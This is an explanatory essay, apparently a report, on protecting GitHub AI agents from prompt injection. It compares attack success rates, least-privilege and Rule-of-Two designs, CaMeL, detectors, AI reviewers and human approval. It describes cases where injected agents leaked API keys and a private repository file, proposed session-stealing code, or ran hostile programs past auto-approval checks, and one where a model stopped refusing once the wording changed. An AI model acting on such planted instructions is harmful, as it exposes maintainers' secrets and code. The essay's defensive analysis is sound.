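Gray Swan gives developers the competition attacks on their own models, so a developer that trains on them may improve more on this benchmark than against new attacks. Gray Swan also keeps changing the benchmark. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes a 2.0% rate for Opus 5 with 15 attempts. The 4.8% rate for the same model comes from a later version, for which Anthropic reported on nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

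The attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 depended heavily on the test. It was 0.5% over all attempts in the competition, but 2.5% when Gray Swan replayed selected attacks that had already beaten at least one model. In another Gray Swan test, a single "very strong" attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test. It also reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often of the models compared. Ignoring injected instructions and refusing a user's harmful request are different abilities, and a model can improve at the first while getting worse at the second.

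The small models that suit triage bots have improved too. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that in coding and computer-use tests, Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's bigger models at resisting attackers who adapted their attempts. It still did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when operating a computer through its screen.

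Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI scored GPT-6 Sol's robustness at 99.99% against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect ones. The model failed about one indirect test in 35, compared with one direct test in 10,000. OpenAI reports its results differently from Anthropic, and comparing them would also require knowing how hard each company's attacks were. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI tested the earlier GPT-5.5 only against known attacks that arrived through connections to other services.

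### One attempt at each of 10,000 projects

An attacker can send an injection to many projects, so even a low success rate may produce several victims. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Hamsen and colleagues quote a 21.7% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6. Solving 1 − (1 − p)^100 = 0.217 gives p = 0.00244, or about 0.24% per attempt. They also found more than 10,000 public workflows that used Claude Code Action. If all of these ran Opus 4.6 and an attacker made one attempt on each, the expected number of successes would be 10,000 × 0.00244, or about 24.

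The table repeats the calculation for other models. The first three published rates are the ones Hamsen and colleagues quote. The last comes from the newer benchmark in the Fable 5.1 system card, so it is not strictly comparable.

| Model | Published chance of success | Implied chance per attempt | Expected successes in 10,000 single attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.4% in 10 attempts | 8.4% | 840 |
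| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.7% in 100 attempts | 0.52% | 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.7% in 100 attempts | 0.24% | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% in 15 attempts | 0.067% | 7 |

Reducing successful attacks from 840 to seven would be a great improvement, but one of those seven could be against a project as widely used as Cline.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but the results for Opus 4.5 show that they aren't. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once 38% of the time in ten attempts and 99% of the time in 100. The Decoder gives the measured rates as 33.6% and 63%. Probably some combinations of attack and task work easily and others almost never work, however often the attacker tries.

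Suppose, as an extreme case, that one bot in 20 obeys every injection and the rest obey none. A single attempt at a randomly chosen bot succeeds 5% of the time, and the chance that at least one of 100 attempts at that bot succeeds is also 5%. Working backwards from the second figure would suggest that a single attempt almost never succeeds. For Opus 4.5, working backwards from the rate for 100 attempts gives about 1% per attempt, but the measured rate was 4.7%. If Opus 4.6 behaves similarly, the estimate of 24 successes could be several times too low.

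The calculation also assumes that every workflow is equally exposed. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in one restricted coding set-up, according to VentureBeat. When it operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. GitHub workflows also differ in what the agent can do and who can start it, so a successful injection might cause only a wrong label.

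Projects that use the same model tend to share its weaknesses, which makes the number of successful attacks harder to predict. In the competition, attacks that had beaten a Claude or GPT model worked at least half the time when Gray Swan repeated them on the same model and task. One attack template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Many projects also copy their workflows from the same examples. An attacker who sent one text to 10,000 projects might therefore succeed against none of them or against hundreds, even if the average over many different texts were 24.

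### Attackers who adapt

These calculations leave out attackers who learn from their failures. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues found that attackers who adapt to a defence can usually beat it, even when its makers had reported attack success rates near zero.

Anthropic's own tests support the same conclusion. Anthropic gave Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns to write better injections, 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models were allowed to reason before answering. The last column shows the results with Anthropic's separate injection detectors added.

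| Model | Older Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |

When only the attacker changed, Opus 5 went from resisting nearly every injected instruction to following more than nine in ten. A developer who had seen only the first result would have greatly overestimated the model's resistance.

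The results for Fable 5.1 are harder to interpret because it did not answer every request. When one of Anthropic's safety filters flags a request as being about hacking, it can pass the request to the older Opus 4.8. All of the stronger attacker's successes were on requests that Opus 4.8 answered. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests and followed none of the injections in them.

That may mean Fable 5.1 is extremely resistant. But the filter sent about 64% of requests to the older model, presumably including those that looked most like hacking, so Fable 5.1 may have received the easier ones. Because of the filter, a maintainer who chooses Fable 5.1 for its resistance may also sometimes get Opus 4.8 instead. This seems especially likely when an injection mentions commands or passwords.

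Anthropic argues that the stronger attacker's success rates are much higher than a real attacker could expect. Shade trained on the same 40 scenarios used to test it, and it could try each one many times. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent, and each further attempt makes detection more likely.

The first part of this argument is weaker on GitHub than elsewhere. Public projects usually publish their workflow files, which often contain the agent's standing instructions. An attacker could copy these files and test injections on the copy without alerting anyone, much as Isbarov and colleagues did. The attacker would still have to guess some things, such as which version of the model is running.

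The point about detection is stronger. At the rates calculated above, an attacker would need an average of about 12 attempts per success against Haiku 4.5, about 410 against Opus 4.6 and about 1,500 against Fable 5.1. Each attempt on a public project leaves an issue or pull request that others can read, and GitHub can suspend the account that posted it. A model that spots an injection can also warn the maintainers, as Claude did at ambient-code.

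However, an attacker who tries each project only once gives each maintainer one suspicious issue to notice. GitHub and the model's developer are much better placed to see that the same account or text has appeared in hundreds of projects. The risk that a low success rate adds for the attacker therefore depends largely on whether GitHub and the developer look for such patterns and how quickly they act.

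## The second view: limit what the reading agent can do

Supporters of the second view assume that some injections will succeed and try to minimise what an attacker can do with each one. If an attacker sent one injection to each of 10,000 projects and seven succeeded, the harm would depend on what those seven bots could do. If they could only label issues, the result would be seven wrong labels, but a bot that could reach publishing credentials might let the attacker repeat the unauthorised release at Cline.

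The expected harm from an injection attempt is the chance that the model complies multiplied by the damage if it does. Training reduces the chance, but Anthropic's tests with the stronger version of Shade showed that a developer can't be sure by how much until a better attacker tries. Limiting the bot's permissions reduces the damage, and those limits stay the same however good the injection is, so a bot without access to a credential can't leak it.

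GitHub built Agentic Workflows, its system for running AI agents in pipelines, on this principle. Its engineers write in *Under the hood* (2026) that they assume an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, and will misuse whatever channels it has. The same limits then apply whether the agent has followed an injection or misunderstood its task.

### Least privilege and the agent's own key

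Least privilege is the rule that each program should get only the access its job requires. In an AI workflow, the rule applies to the workflow token, the other credentials on the runner, the model's tools and the internet addresses it can contact.

Datadog had applied the rule across the company before hackerbot-claw attacked. The workflow that ran the attacker's command had a token with permission to change pull requests, but Datadog had blocked all pipelines from creating or approving them. Hamsen and colleagues also describe removing unused secrets from thousands of repositories and replacing long-lasting credentials with narrow ones that a workflow requests when it runs. The new credentials expire quickly, whereas the one stolen from Cline apparently still worked eight days after the flaw became public.

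An agent does need a key to a paid AI service. Microsoft's security researchers found that Claude Code Action didn't fully protect this key. Anthropic had provided a sandbox that removed credentials before Claude ran shell commands, but Claude's file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox. In a test workflow that strangers could start, an injection led Claude to reveal the key through that tool. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and on 5 May Anthropic blocked the tool from reading the relevant system files.

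GitHub runs its agent in a container, a sealed-off part of the runner, and keeps the key outside it. The agent sends requests for the model to a separate program called a proxy, which holds the key and adds it to each request before passing the request on. GitHub's *Security Architecture* cautions that the proxy doesn't check which program in the container is calling. Injected commands could therefore still use the AI service at the owner's expense, but they couldn't copy the key and use it elsewhere.

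The container can't be completely empty, because a coding agent needs compilers and other tools. GitHub gives the agent read-only access to most of the runner's files and hides selected folders by placing empty ones over them. Its engineers call this a trade-off between security and usefulness, and every exception increases the risk that they expose the wrong file.

### The Rule of Two

Least privilege is less help when an agent seems to need everything. In October 2025, Meta proposed the Agents Rule of Two for such cases. An agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these abilities:

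- It processes text that an outsider may have written.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

If a job requires all three, a person should supervise the agent, for example by approving its actions. Microsoft recommends the rule for AI workflows on GitHub.

In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison had already called a similar combination the "lethal trifecta". He was writing about a May 2025 attack on agents connected to GitHub through its MCP server. A stranger could post an issue in a public project that led an agent to disclose information from the user's private projects, because the agent treated the issue as a request from its user. Willison's trifecta is about stealing data, while Meta's rule also covers harmful changes.

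A triage bot has to read strangers' text, so its maintainer must choose between giving it access to secrets and letting it make changes. Removing access to secrets usually limits the bot less, since it doesn't need a publishing credential to label a bug report. The maintainer can also keep the bot from changing anything itself and have a script make one small, fixed kind of change for it.

Maintainers can easily apply the rule too narrowly. Cline's triage workflow held no publishing credentials, but it shared a cache with workflows that did. Someone who counted only the triage bot's own abilities might have found just two, so the count has to include everything the bot's output can reach.

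Two abilities can also be enough for an attack. Microsoft describes a bot on a copy of a large documentation project that could search and read the files and propose changes. An issue disguised as a feature request led the bot to open a pull request containing hidden code, which would have stolen the login sessions of people who visited the published site. The bot could read outside text and propose changes, but it arguably had no access to private data. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy to test injections, and the change could have done harm only if someone had merged it. Requiring a person to review the bot's pull requests would have given the project a chance to catch the hidden code.

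### Datadog's workflow with three labels

Hamsen and colleagues published a sample workflow that gives the model very little to misuse. It labels pull requests by their titles:

1. Somebody opens or edits a pull request, which starts the workflow.
2. A script saves the title and number in a file. It handles the title as data, so the server can't run part of it as a command.
3. Claude receives a fixed instruction to read that file, choose "new-feature", "bug-fix" or "documentation", and write only that choice in a second file. Its tool list allows it to read the first file and edit the second.
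4. An ordinary script reads the answer and compares it with the three permitted labels. If the answer is anything else, the workflow stops.
5. The last step receives the workflow token and attaches the label.

Suppose an injection in the title gives the attacker complete control of Claude's answer. If the answer is one of the three labels, the pull request may get the wrong one. If it is anything else, such as a command or a web address, the script rejects it and the pull request gets no label.

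The attacker's influence can be measured in bits, with a choice among *k* options counting as log₂ *k* bits. Three labels give the attacker at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits per run. Counting a deliberate failure as a fourth outcome raises the limit to two bits.

The limit applies even to secrets. If Claude read a key made of 128 random bits, revealing the whole key through the three labels would take at least 81 runs. By contrast, the triage bot that hackerbot-claw attacked at Datadog also wrote an explanation for staff to read. An explanation of 200 letters and spaces could carry up to 200 × log₂ 27, or about 950 bits, which is enough for a password or a false story.

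These figures assume that the software enforces Claude's tool list, and RyotaK's bypasses show that it may not. The tool list is also the only thing that keeps Claude from reading the workflow token. The sample fetches the project's code without the one-line fix that Isbarov and colleagues recommend, so the token is already in the project folder before the last step.

The sample also fetches the contributor's version of the project, so Claude might read an altered instruction file as well as the title. As long as the tool list is enforced, this wouldn't matter, because the final script would still accept only three answers. The maintainer therefore doesn't need to predict every place where an attacker might put an injection.

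The published sample keeps Claude Code Action's default rule that only people with write access to the project can trigger the action. To label strangers' pull requests, a maintainer would have to relax at least that rule. She would then pay for another run whenever a stranger edited a title, and no check on the model's output can prevent that expense.

### Two models and a plan made in advance

A labeller can work under such tight limits because it only has to choose among three answers. An assistant that handles varied requests needs more freedom. In April 2023, Willison proposed splitting such an assistant into two models, which is often called the dual-LLM pattern. The privileged model can use tools but never sees outside text, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools.

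Suppose the recipe app's maintainer asks her assistant to send the release plan to the tester named in issue 12:

1. The privileged model reads her request and asks for the tester's address from issue 12.
2. An ordinary program, the controller, fetches the issue and gives it to the quarantined model.
3. The quarantined model finds an address. The controller stores it under the name TESTER and tells the privileged model only that TESTER now exists.
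4. The privileged model orders the controller to send the plan to TESTER.
5. The controller puts in the real address and sends the email.

If a stranger adds an instruction to the issue to delete the project, the privileged model never reads it, and the quarantined model can't delete anything. But the stranger can still get the quarantined model to return the wrong address. The privileged model then carries out its original plan and sends the file to the stranger.

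*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, addresses this gap with a system called CaMeL. The privileged model writes its whole plan as a short program before anything reads the issue. An interpreter then runs the program and records where each piece of data came from and who may see it. Anything computed from that data inherits the record. In the example, the interpreter would record that the address came from a public issue and that only the maintainer's team may read the release plan.

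Before using a tool, the interpreter checks these records against a fixed policy. A sensible policy would allow the plan to go only to people who already have access to it. If the address belonged to anyone else, the interpreter would stop and could ask the maintainer for permission. The check does not involve a model that an injection could manipulate.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, the simulated office to which Choi and colleagues later added forged data. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. The loss is modest, but the guarantees depend on how good the policies are, and somebody has to write those for each tool. People who are often asked for permission may also start approving requests without reading them.

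This approach works badly for jobs whose steps depend on text the agent hasn't read yet. If the maintainer asks her assistant to do whatever issue 12 requests, the privileged model can't plan the work without reading the issue. An agent that fixes bugs has a similar problem, since its next command often depends on an error message. CaMeL suits office tasks with predictable steps better than open-ended work on code.

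Forged data are a harder test than injected instructions. Choi and colleagues explain why by dividing the model's input into the operator's instructions *I*, trusted data *T* and untrusted data *U*. The attacker can add text *A* only to *U*. In simplified notation, where *M* is the model's response, the two attacks work when:

- for an injected instruction, *M*(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ *M*(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*);
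- for forged data, *M*(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ *M*(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*).

In the first case, the model acts as if the operator had written the attacker's text. In the second, it acts as if the text came from a trusted source, such as GitHub's record of who wrote a comment. A defence that only separates *I* from everything else does not prevent the second case. Keeping *T* and *U* apart requires records that no model can rewrite, such as a review status that a script reads directly from GitHub.

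When Choi and colleagues tried strict tracking of this sort, the agent completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as before. This loss is much larger than the one reported for CaMeL, though the two experiments used different models and set-ups. A maintainer can't assume that an agent with strong data tracking will fail only a few more tasks in a hundred.

### GitHub's Agentic Workflows

GitHub offers ordinary projects a less strict version of the same separation. A maintainer describes a job in plain language, and GitHub's software turns the description into a workflow with built-in limits. The system entered public preview on 11 June (GitHub, 2026).

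The first limit is on what the agent reads. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter that hides issues, comments and other items according to who wrote them and whether anyone has vetted them. A better-written injection can get past a filter that looks for suspicious wording, but not past this one. But a triage bot must read reports from strangers, so its maintainer has to let those reports through the filter.

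The agent has read-only permissions while it works, and a firewall limits the internet addresses it can reach. It can't post or change anything on GitHub directly, so it places each proposed change in a queue.

After the agent stops, ordinary programs check the queue. They allow only the kinds of change the maintainer listed, such as comments or pull requests, and only up to a set number. They also remove secrets and unwanted web addresses. A second AI agent then checks the queue for leaked credentials, malicious code and breaches of policy, and passes or fails it. If it passes, separate jobs with write permission make the changes. The sequence closely resembles Datadog's sample, but an attacker can do far more with a queue of comments and code than with three labels.

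As of October 2026, GitHub's code scanning also includes a feature that detects risks such as indirect prompt injection in AI applications and agents. It examines proposed changes to code, so it might warn a maintainer, before an attacker finds the weakness, that a new workflow exposes an agent to strangers' text. It doesn't limit an agent that is already running.

GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests* describes a general AI scan and says that owners must switch on the scan for AI applications separately. The general scan's findings can't block a merge, and it skips pull requests from forks, the copies of a project through which strangers usually contribute. If the scan for AI applications has the same restrictions, it will mainly help maintainers find their own mistakes. Wang and colleagues' 496 confirmed flaws suggest that there are many such mistakes.

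### GitLost

In July 2026, researchers at the security company Noma showed how one permission could defeat these safeguards. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started when somebody assigned an issue. The workflow read the issue's title and body and posted a comment in reply. It also had read access to the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

The researchers opened an issue in a public repository and wrote it as a request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. An automated process assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent fetched a file from a private repository and published its contents in a public comment. An attacker would have needed only the ability to open an issue.

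The workflow wrongly assumed that whoever wrote an assigned issue could see everything the agent could see. Assignment might have served as a check if a maintainer had read each issue before assigning it, but the automated process removed that check. GitHub's published design suggests why its other limits had so little effect:

| Safeguard | Why it would not stop this leak |
|---|---|
| Read-only permissions | Reading the private file was the harmful step |
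| Keys kept outside the agent's container | The agent disclosed an ordinary project file, not a key |
| Firewall | The file left through a comment on GitHub, which the workflow had to be able to post |
| Limits on the kind and number of changes | The attack needed only one comment, which the workflow allowed |
| Removal of secrets from comments | Private text need not look like a password or a token |

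Levi says that GitHub also had guardrails against this kind of disclosure, and that the model stopped refusing after the researchers varied the wording. He does not make clear which guardrails he means, but the last protection for the private file depended on how a model interpreted a stranger's request. The second view is meant to avoid that dependence.

Levi treats the result as a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blames a misconfigured workflow. The default settings support the second description. According to GitHub's documentation, an agent can normally read its own repository and public ones but needs extra authentication to read other private repositories, so the organisation must have granted that access. The *Security Architecture* document also warns that the checks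 on an agent's changes don't protect against wrongly assigned permissions.

But a maintainer could reasonably have expected more protection from a system with so many layers. Each layer did roughly what GitHub had designed it to do, but none checked whether the people who could see the agent's output were allowed to see the data it had read. CaMeL keeps records to make that check possible. The Rule of Two would also have flagged the workflow, because it combined a stranger's text, private data and a public comment.

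The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reported that the flaw had no code fix, and that GitHub had not added Noma's proposed warning about sharing keys between repositories to its documentation. Code could prevent the leak by blocking public posts once the agent has read something private, although no patch will make the model immune to prompt injection. GitHub had said in March that it would add controls based on whether information was public or private. Until such a rule is in place, an owner can remove the agent's extra read access or let only issues from trusted people start it.

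Some projects would lose useful work if their agents couldn't access other repositories. GitHub describes how the team that builds Aspire, a set of tools for programmers, uses an agentic workflow to turn merged product changes into proposed documentation changes in a different repository. A specialist reviews what the agent writes. An agent can work across repositories more safely if it starts from text the project has already approved, but a bot that answers strangers has to start from what they write.

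### When the harmful output is a verdict

Datadog's sample works because a wrong label does little harm. Suppose the maintainer of the recipe app replaces the three permitted words with two, "approve" and "reject", and has the last step merge whatever Claude approves. The attacker's influence falls from 1.58 bits to one bit per run, but that bit now determines whether a stranger's code goes into the app.

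This can happen even when Claude reads only what it should, reaches no secrets and gives one of the permitted answers. The script can check that the answer is a valid word, but it can't check whether "approve" is correct without reviewing the code. The instruction files in the GitInject tests distorted ordinary reviews in the same way.

GitHub's own system depends on such a verdict at one point. The agent that checks the queue for threats has no write permission, but it decides whether the changes go ahead. By default, it uses the same AI engine as the agent it checks. An injection that causes the first agent to write something harmful might also appear in the material the second one reads. If both follow it, the attacker can still make only the kinds of change the workflow allows, but those may include a pull request with harmful code.

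Permissions can limit the harm from a false approval. Datadog doesn't let pipelines approve pull requests. GitHub attributes pull requests from its automated Copilot agents to the person who set up the automation, and that person can't approve them. In both cases, somebody else has to decide whether to approve, so the maintainer gets back some of the work she wanted to give to the bot. If she wants to rely on the bot's verdict, she has to protect the bot's judgement, which is the aim of the third view.

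## The third view: add more reviewers, detectors and human approval

Supporters of the third view place more AI reviewers, injection detectors or people between a stranger's text and any action it could cause, because only another judgement can show whether a reviewer was right to approve a change. A reviewer can also object to a particular pull request, which a permission setting can't do because it only allows or forbids pull requests in general.

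No single check has to be very good. If one reviewer misses one malicious change in ten, and another misses one in ten for unrelated reasons, only one in a hundred will get past both. A third such reviewer would bring that down to one in a thousand.

### When two reviewers make the same mistakes

This arithmetic depends on the words "for unrelated reasons". Suppose each reviewer misses a malicious change with probability *p*, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both reviewers always miss the same changes. The chance that both miss a change is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). For *p* = 10%, this gives:

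| Correlation between misses | Chance that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% |
| 1 | 10% |

A maintainer who runs the same model twice on the same text may be close to the bottom row. In the GitInject tests on GitHub, each attack gave the same result in all five runs, so a second run would not have caught any attack the first missed. The same planted text can also work against two different models. One template in the Gray Swan competition worked against nine models.

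Even without an attacker, AI judges often err together. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested panels of models that vote on the quality of other models' answers. However many judges a panel had, it was equivalent to only about 2.3 to 3.1 independent votes, and it did not meaningfully outperform its best single member. If every pair of judges has the same correlation *ρ*, *n* judges are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, which approaches 1/*ρ* as the panel grows. By that formula, the paper's ceiling implies a correlation of roughly 0.32 to 0.43. A second reviewer would then cut misses by about half, rather than the nine tenths expected if reviewers erred independently.

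Using a second reviewer from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more of their errors, which is a reason to mix suppliers. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. The two studies used different tasks, and neither was about malicious code. The 2025 study also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, so better models may not solve the problem.

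A second check is more likely to be independent if it uses different evidence, such as the results of running the code, the contributor's history, or the judgment of a person who hasn't read the planted text.

The maintainer also has to decide what happens when the checks disagree. If any objection blocks a change, fewer attacks get through, but more harmless changes are blocked too. Two independent reviewers that each object to 5% of harmless changes would block 9.75% of them. If both must object to block a change, false alarms become rare, but an attacker needs to fool only one reviewer.

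### BewAIre at Datadog

Datadog chose the second arrangement for BewAIre, its system for spotting malicious code changes. The company gets nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, more than its security staff could read closely. *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs* (Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version in which one model read each change and labeled it benign or malicious. The prototype raised false alarms on over 10% of harmless changes, or about 1,000 a week at Datadog's volume. Six months of work on the instructions and test examples brought the rate below 0.03%, or about three a week.

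Lamb and colleagues also report accuracy above 99.3%, but malicious changes are so rare that a system could score well on accuracy by calling everything harmless. BewAIre's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on malicious and harmless changes, was above 93.5%. From that figure we can conclude only that it caught at least 87% of the malicious changes, the minimum if it raised no false alarms.

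The newer version, which Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues, in *From single pull requests to full software packages*, explain, has two stages:

1. A cheap model reads the change and says whether anything looks suspicious. If it sees nothing, the review ends.
2. A stronger model investigates each flagged change with tools. It can look for commits that somebody quietly reversed, check the software the change depends on, and examine the contributor's account.

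If the second model also finds the change malicious, Datadog's security staff get an alert and decide what to do.

On 690 test changes, the second stage raised accuracy from 97.4% to 99.86% and cut false alarms from 17 to none. These percentages correspond to 18 errors before and one after, so each setup apparently missed one attack. If an injection gets the cheap first-stage model to answer "benign", the change never reaches the better second-stage model, which therefore can't catch the attack.

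Datadog therefore made the cheap model flag more readily. It also added an ordinary program to catch web addresses that imitate Datadog's own, because the model had sometimes classified them as real. Datadog's testers also attacked BewAIre with prompt injections, but Lamb and colleagues give no success rate. Datadog sells a version of this detection to customers, and outsiders have not published a comparable test.

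BewAIre flagged both of hackerbot-claw's pull requests to Datadog's scanner project. The second-stage model's output included the suspicious file name and the fact that the account was seven days old with no followers. An attacker can't change an account's age or follower count by writing a better pull request, but many of Nakibly and Babo's 43 injections came from older accounts, which would have looked less suspicious.

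The alert still came too late to prevent the attack. In Hamsen and colleagues' timeline, the attacker's command ran 17 seconds after the first pull request opened, and the alert arrived 16 seconds later. That command failed, but the second pull request's command succeeded. BewAIre's warnings helped staff find the faulty workflow. To prevent such an attack, though, a project would have to make its workflows wait for the reviewer's verdict.

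Datadog has since extended BewAIre to the packages that its programmers install, where it detected 95.5% of confirmed malicious examples. Doutre and colleagues estimate that checking a package of median size costs 2.5 cents and checking one larger than 90% of packages costs about seven cents, assuming that only 5% of packages reach the expensive second stage.

### Injection detectors and false alarms

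BewAIre looks for malicious code, whereas an injection detector looks for text meant to direct a model, usually before the agent reads it. The operator can block the text or pass it on with a warning. Detectors can help a great deal, as Anthropic's did against the stronger Shade.

But some detectors flag so much harmless text that an agent could hardly work. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested several detectors on tool outputs from AgentDojo that contained no attack. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the outputs and would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks, since a task involves several outputs and one flag is enough to stop it. PIGuard did almost as badly. Wolf Defender flagged only 0.9%, and Horizon-Labs flagged none.

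A maintainer choosing a detector could easily miss this problem if the trial used only ordinary prose. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but it flagged 66.9% of harmless outputs on τ-bench, another test of agents that use tools.

A low false alarm rate isn't enough either, because a detector that never raises an alarm has no false alarms. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) measured both missed attacks and false alarms, testing for the latter with harmless text that resembles an attack, such as text about security. Two detectors trained specifically on injections wrongly flagged 38% and 47% of this harmless text. Two general safety classifiers flagged 15% and 18%, but they missed far more real attacks. Raising the alarm threshold didn't solve the problem, because the injection detectors gave confidence scores above 90% to roughly a third of the harmless texts they blocked. A security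 project whose users write bug reports about prompt injection would presumably see many such false alarms.

Even a good detector will raise mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose one issue in 1,000 contains an injection, and a detector catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. Among 10,000 issues, it would flag nine attacks and about 100 honest reports. Somebody has to read all the flagged issues, or the project will lose the honest reports among them.

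Computing costs are small by comparison. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) tested InjectDefuser, a defence for AI systems that detect phishing sites, which are fake pages built to steal passwords. Attackers put injections on these pages to get them judged harmless. The defence added at least 573 tokens to each check, which cost about $0.00072 with GPT-5, so 10,000 checks would cost a little over $7 extra. It did not materially increase false alarms with capable models, but it was less practical with weaker ones, which a project might choose for a triage bot to save money.

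Detectors that look for instructions also miss forged data, as Choi and colleagues found.

### What people catch and what they approve

People did well in the best-documented real attack. The maintainer who refused Mythos 5's malicious change had one pull request to judge and a public warning about it.

Coding agents, by contrast, ask people for permission again and again. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's requests to run commands or change files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most of these requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users were careless.

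The August article describes a more telling experiment. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks with Claude Code. At some point, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that would not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already seen 50 or more requests.

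The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to care, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with its own product. A maintainer protecting her own code would probably do better than 13.6%. But the decline over a session is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because they get so many.

Frequent permission requests can also lead people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission requests.

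People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than safety, but they show that users read the plans. So the recipe app's maintainer would probably be more useful approving one finished pull request than approving the 60 commands that produced it.

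### Letting a model approve the commands

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, has a second model approve or block the agent's commands. In the experiment, it blocked 937 (89%) of the dangerous commands and allowed 116. The testers had rejected only six of those 116, so requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would still have let 110 through. The testers rejected 13.6% of all the dangerous commands but about 5% of those that auto mode missed, so their errors overlapped somewhat with the model's.

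Auto mode addresses the problem of two models reading the same planted text. The approving model receives the user's requests and the agent's proposed commands, but not the files and web pages the agent has read, where an injection would be, or the agent's explanations, which might repeat one. A separate detector scans incoming material and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

Like BewAIre, the approving model works in two stages. Anthropic reports that the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real commands from its own staff, but raised the share of misses from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. Fifty-two cases are too few for a precise rate, and they were not injections. Anthropic nevertheless calls the 17% "the honest number" and says that auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

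Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, tested auto mode against 72 injection scenarios with ten attempts at each. None of the attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. This is only weak evidence that auto mode helps, because attacks on the latest models without it succeeded just 0.09% of the time on average. The evidence for OpenAI's equivalent, auto-review, is stronger. In the same test, it reduced the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%, a drop of more than two thirds.

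Researchers at the AI Now Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, showed in July 2026 that such a check can approve harmful commands. Their *Exploit Brief* describes how they planted an injection in a copy of a software library and asked Claude Code and Codex to test the library's security. Both agents relied on the library's own files as a guide to testing it and ran the researchers' hostile program. Neither auto mode nor auto-review stopped them to ask a person. In some runs, the model noticed a mismatch in the files and ran the program anyway.

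Anthropic's approving model couldn't see the injection, but it also couldn't see what had persuaded the agent to run the program. The command presumably looked like part of the security test the user had requested. Hiding planted text from a reviewer prevents the text from misleading it directly, but also removes evidence the reviewer might need.

The researchers showed that the check can fail. They say they repeated the attack successfully many times, but they give no success rate. They advise against giving untrusted material to any agent that can run code or reach sensitive systems. They also doubt that human approval would help, because people get tired and tend to accept what a machine recommends.

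Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI drew a narrower conclusion in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. He blamed set-ups that give one agent untrusted text, a command line and access to sensitive systems, with only a safety classifier for protection. His view fits the evidence better. A check that stops most attacks is worth having, but a maintainer shouldn't rely on it alone to protect her credentials from a stranger's library.

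### Five stronger forms of code review

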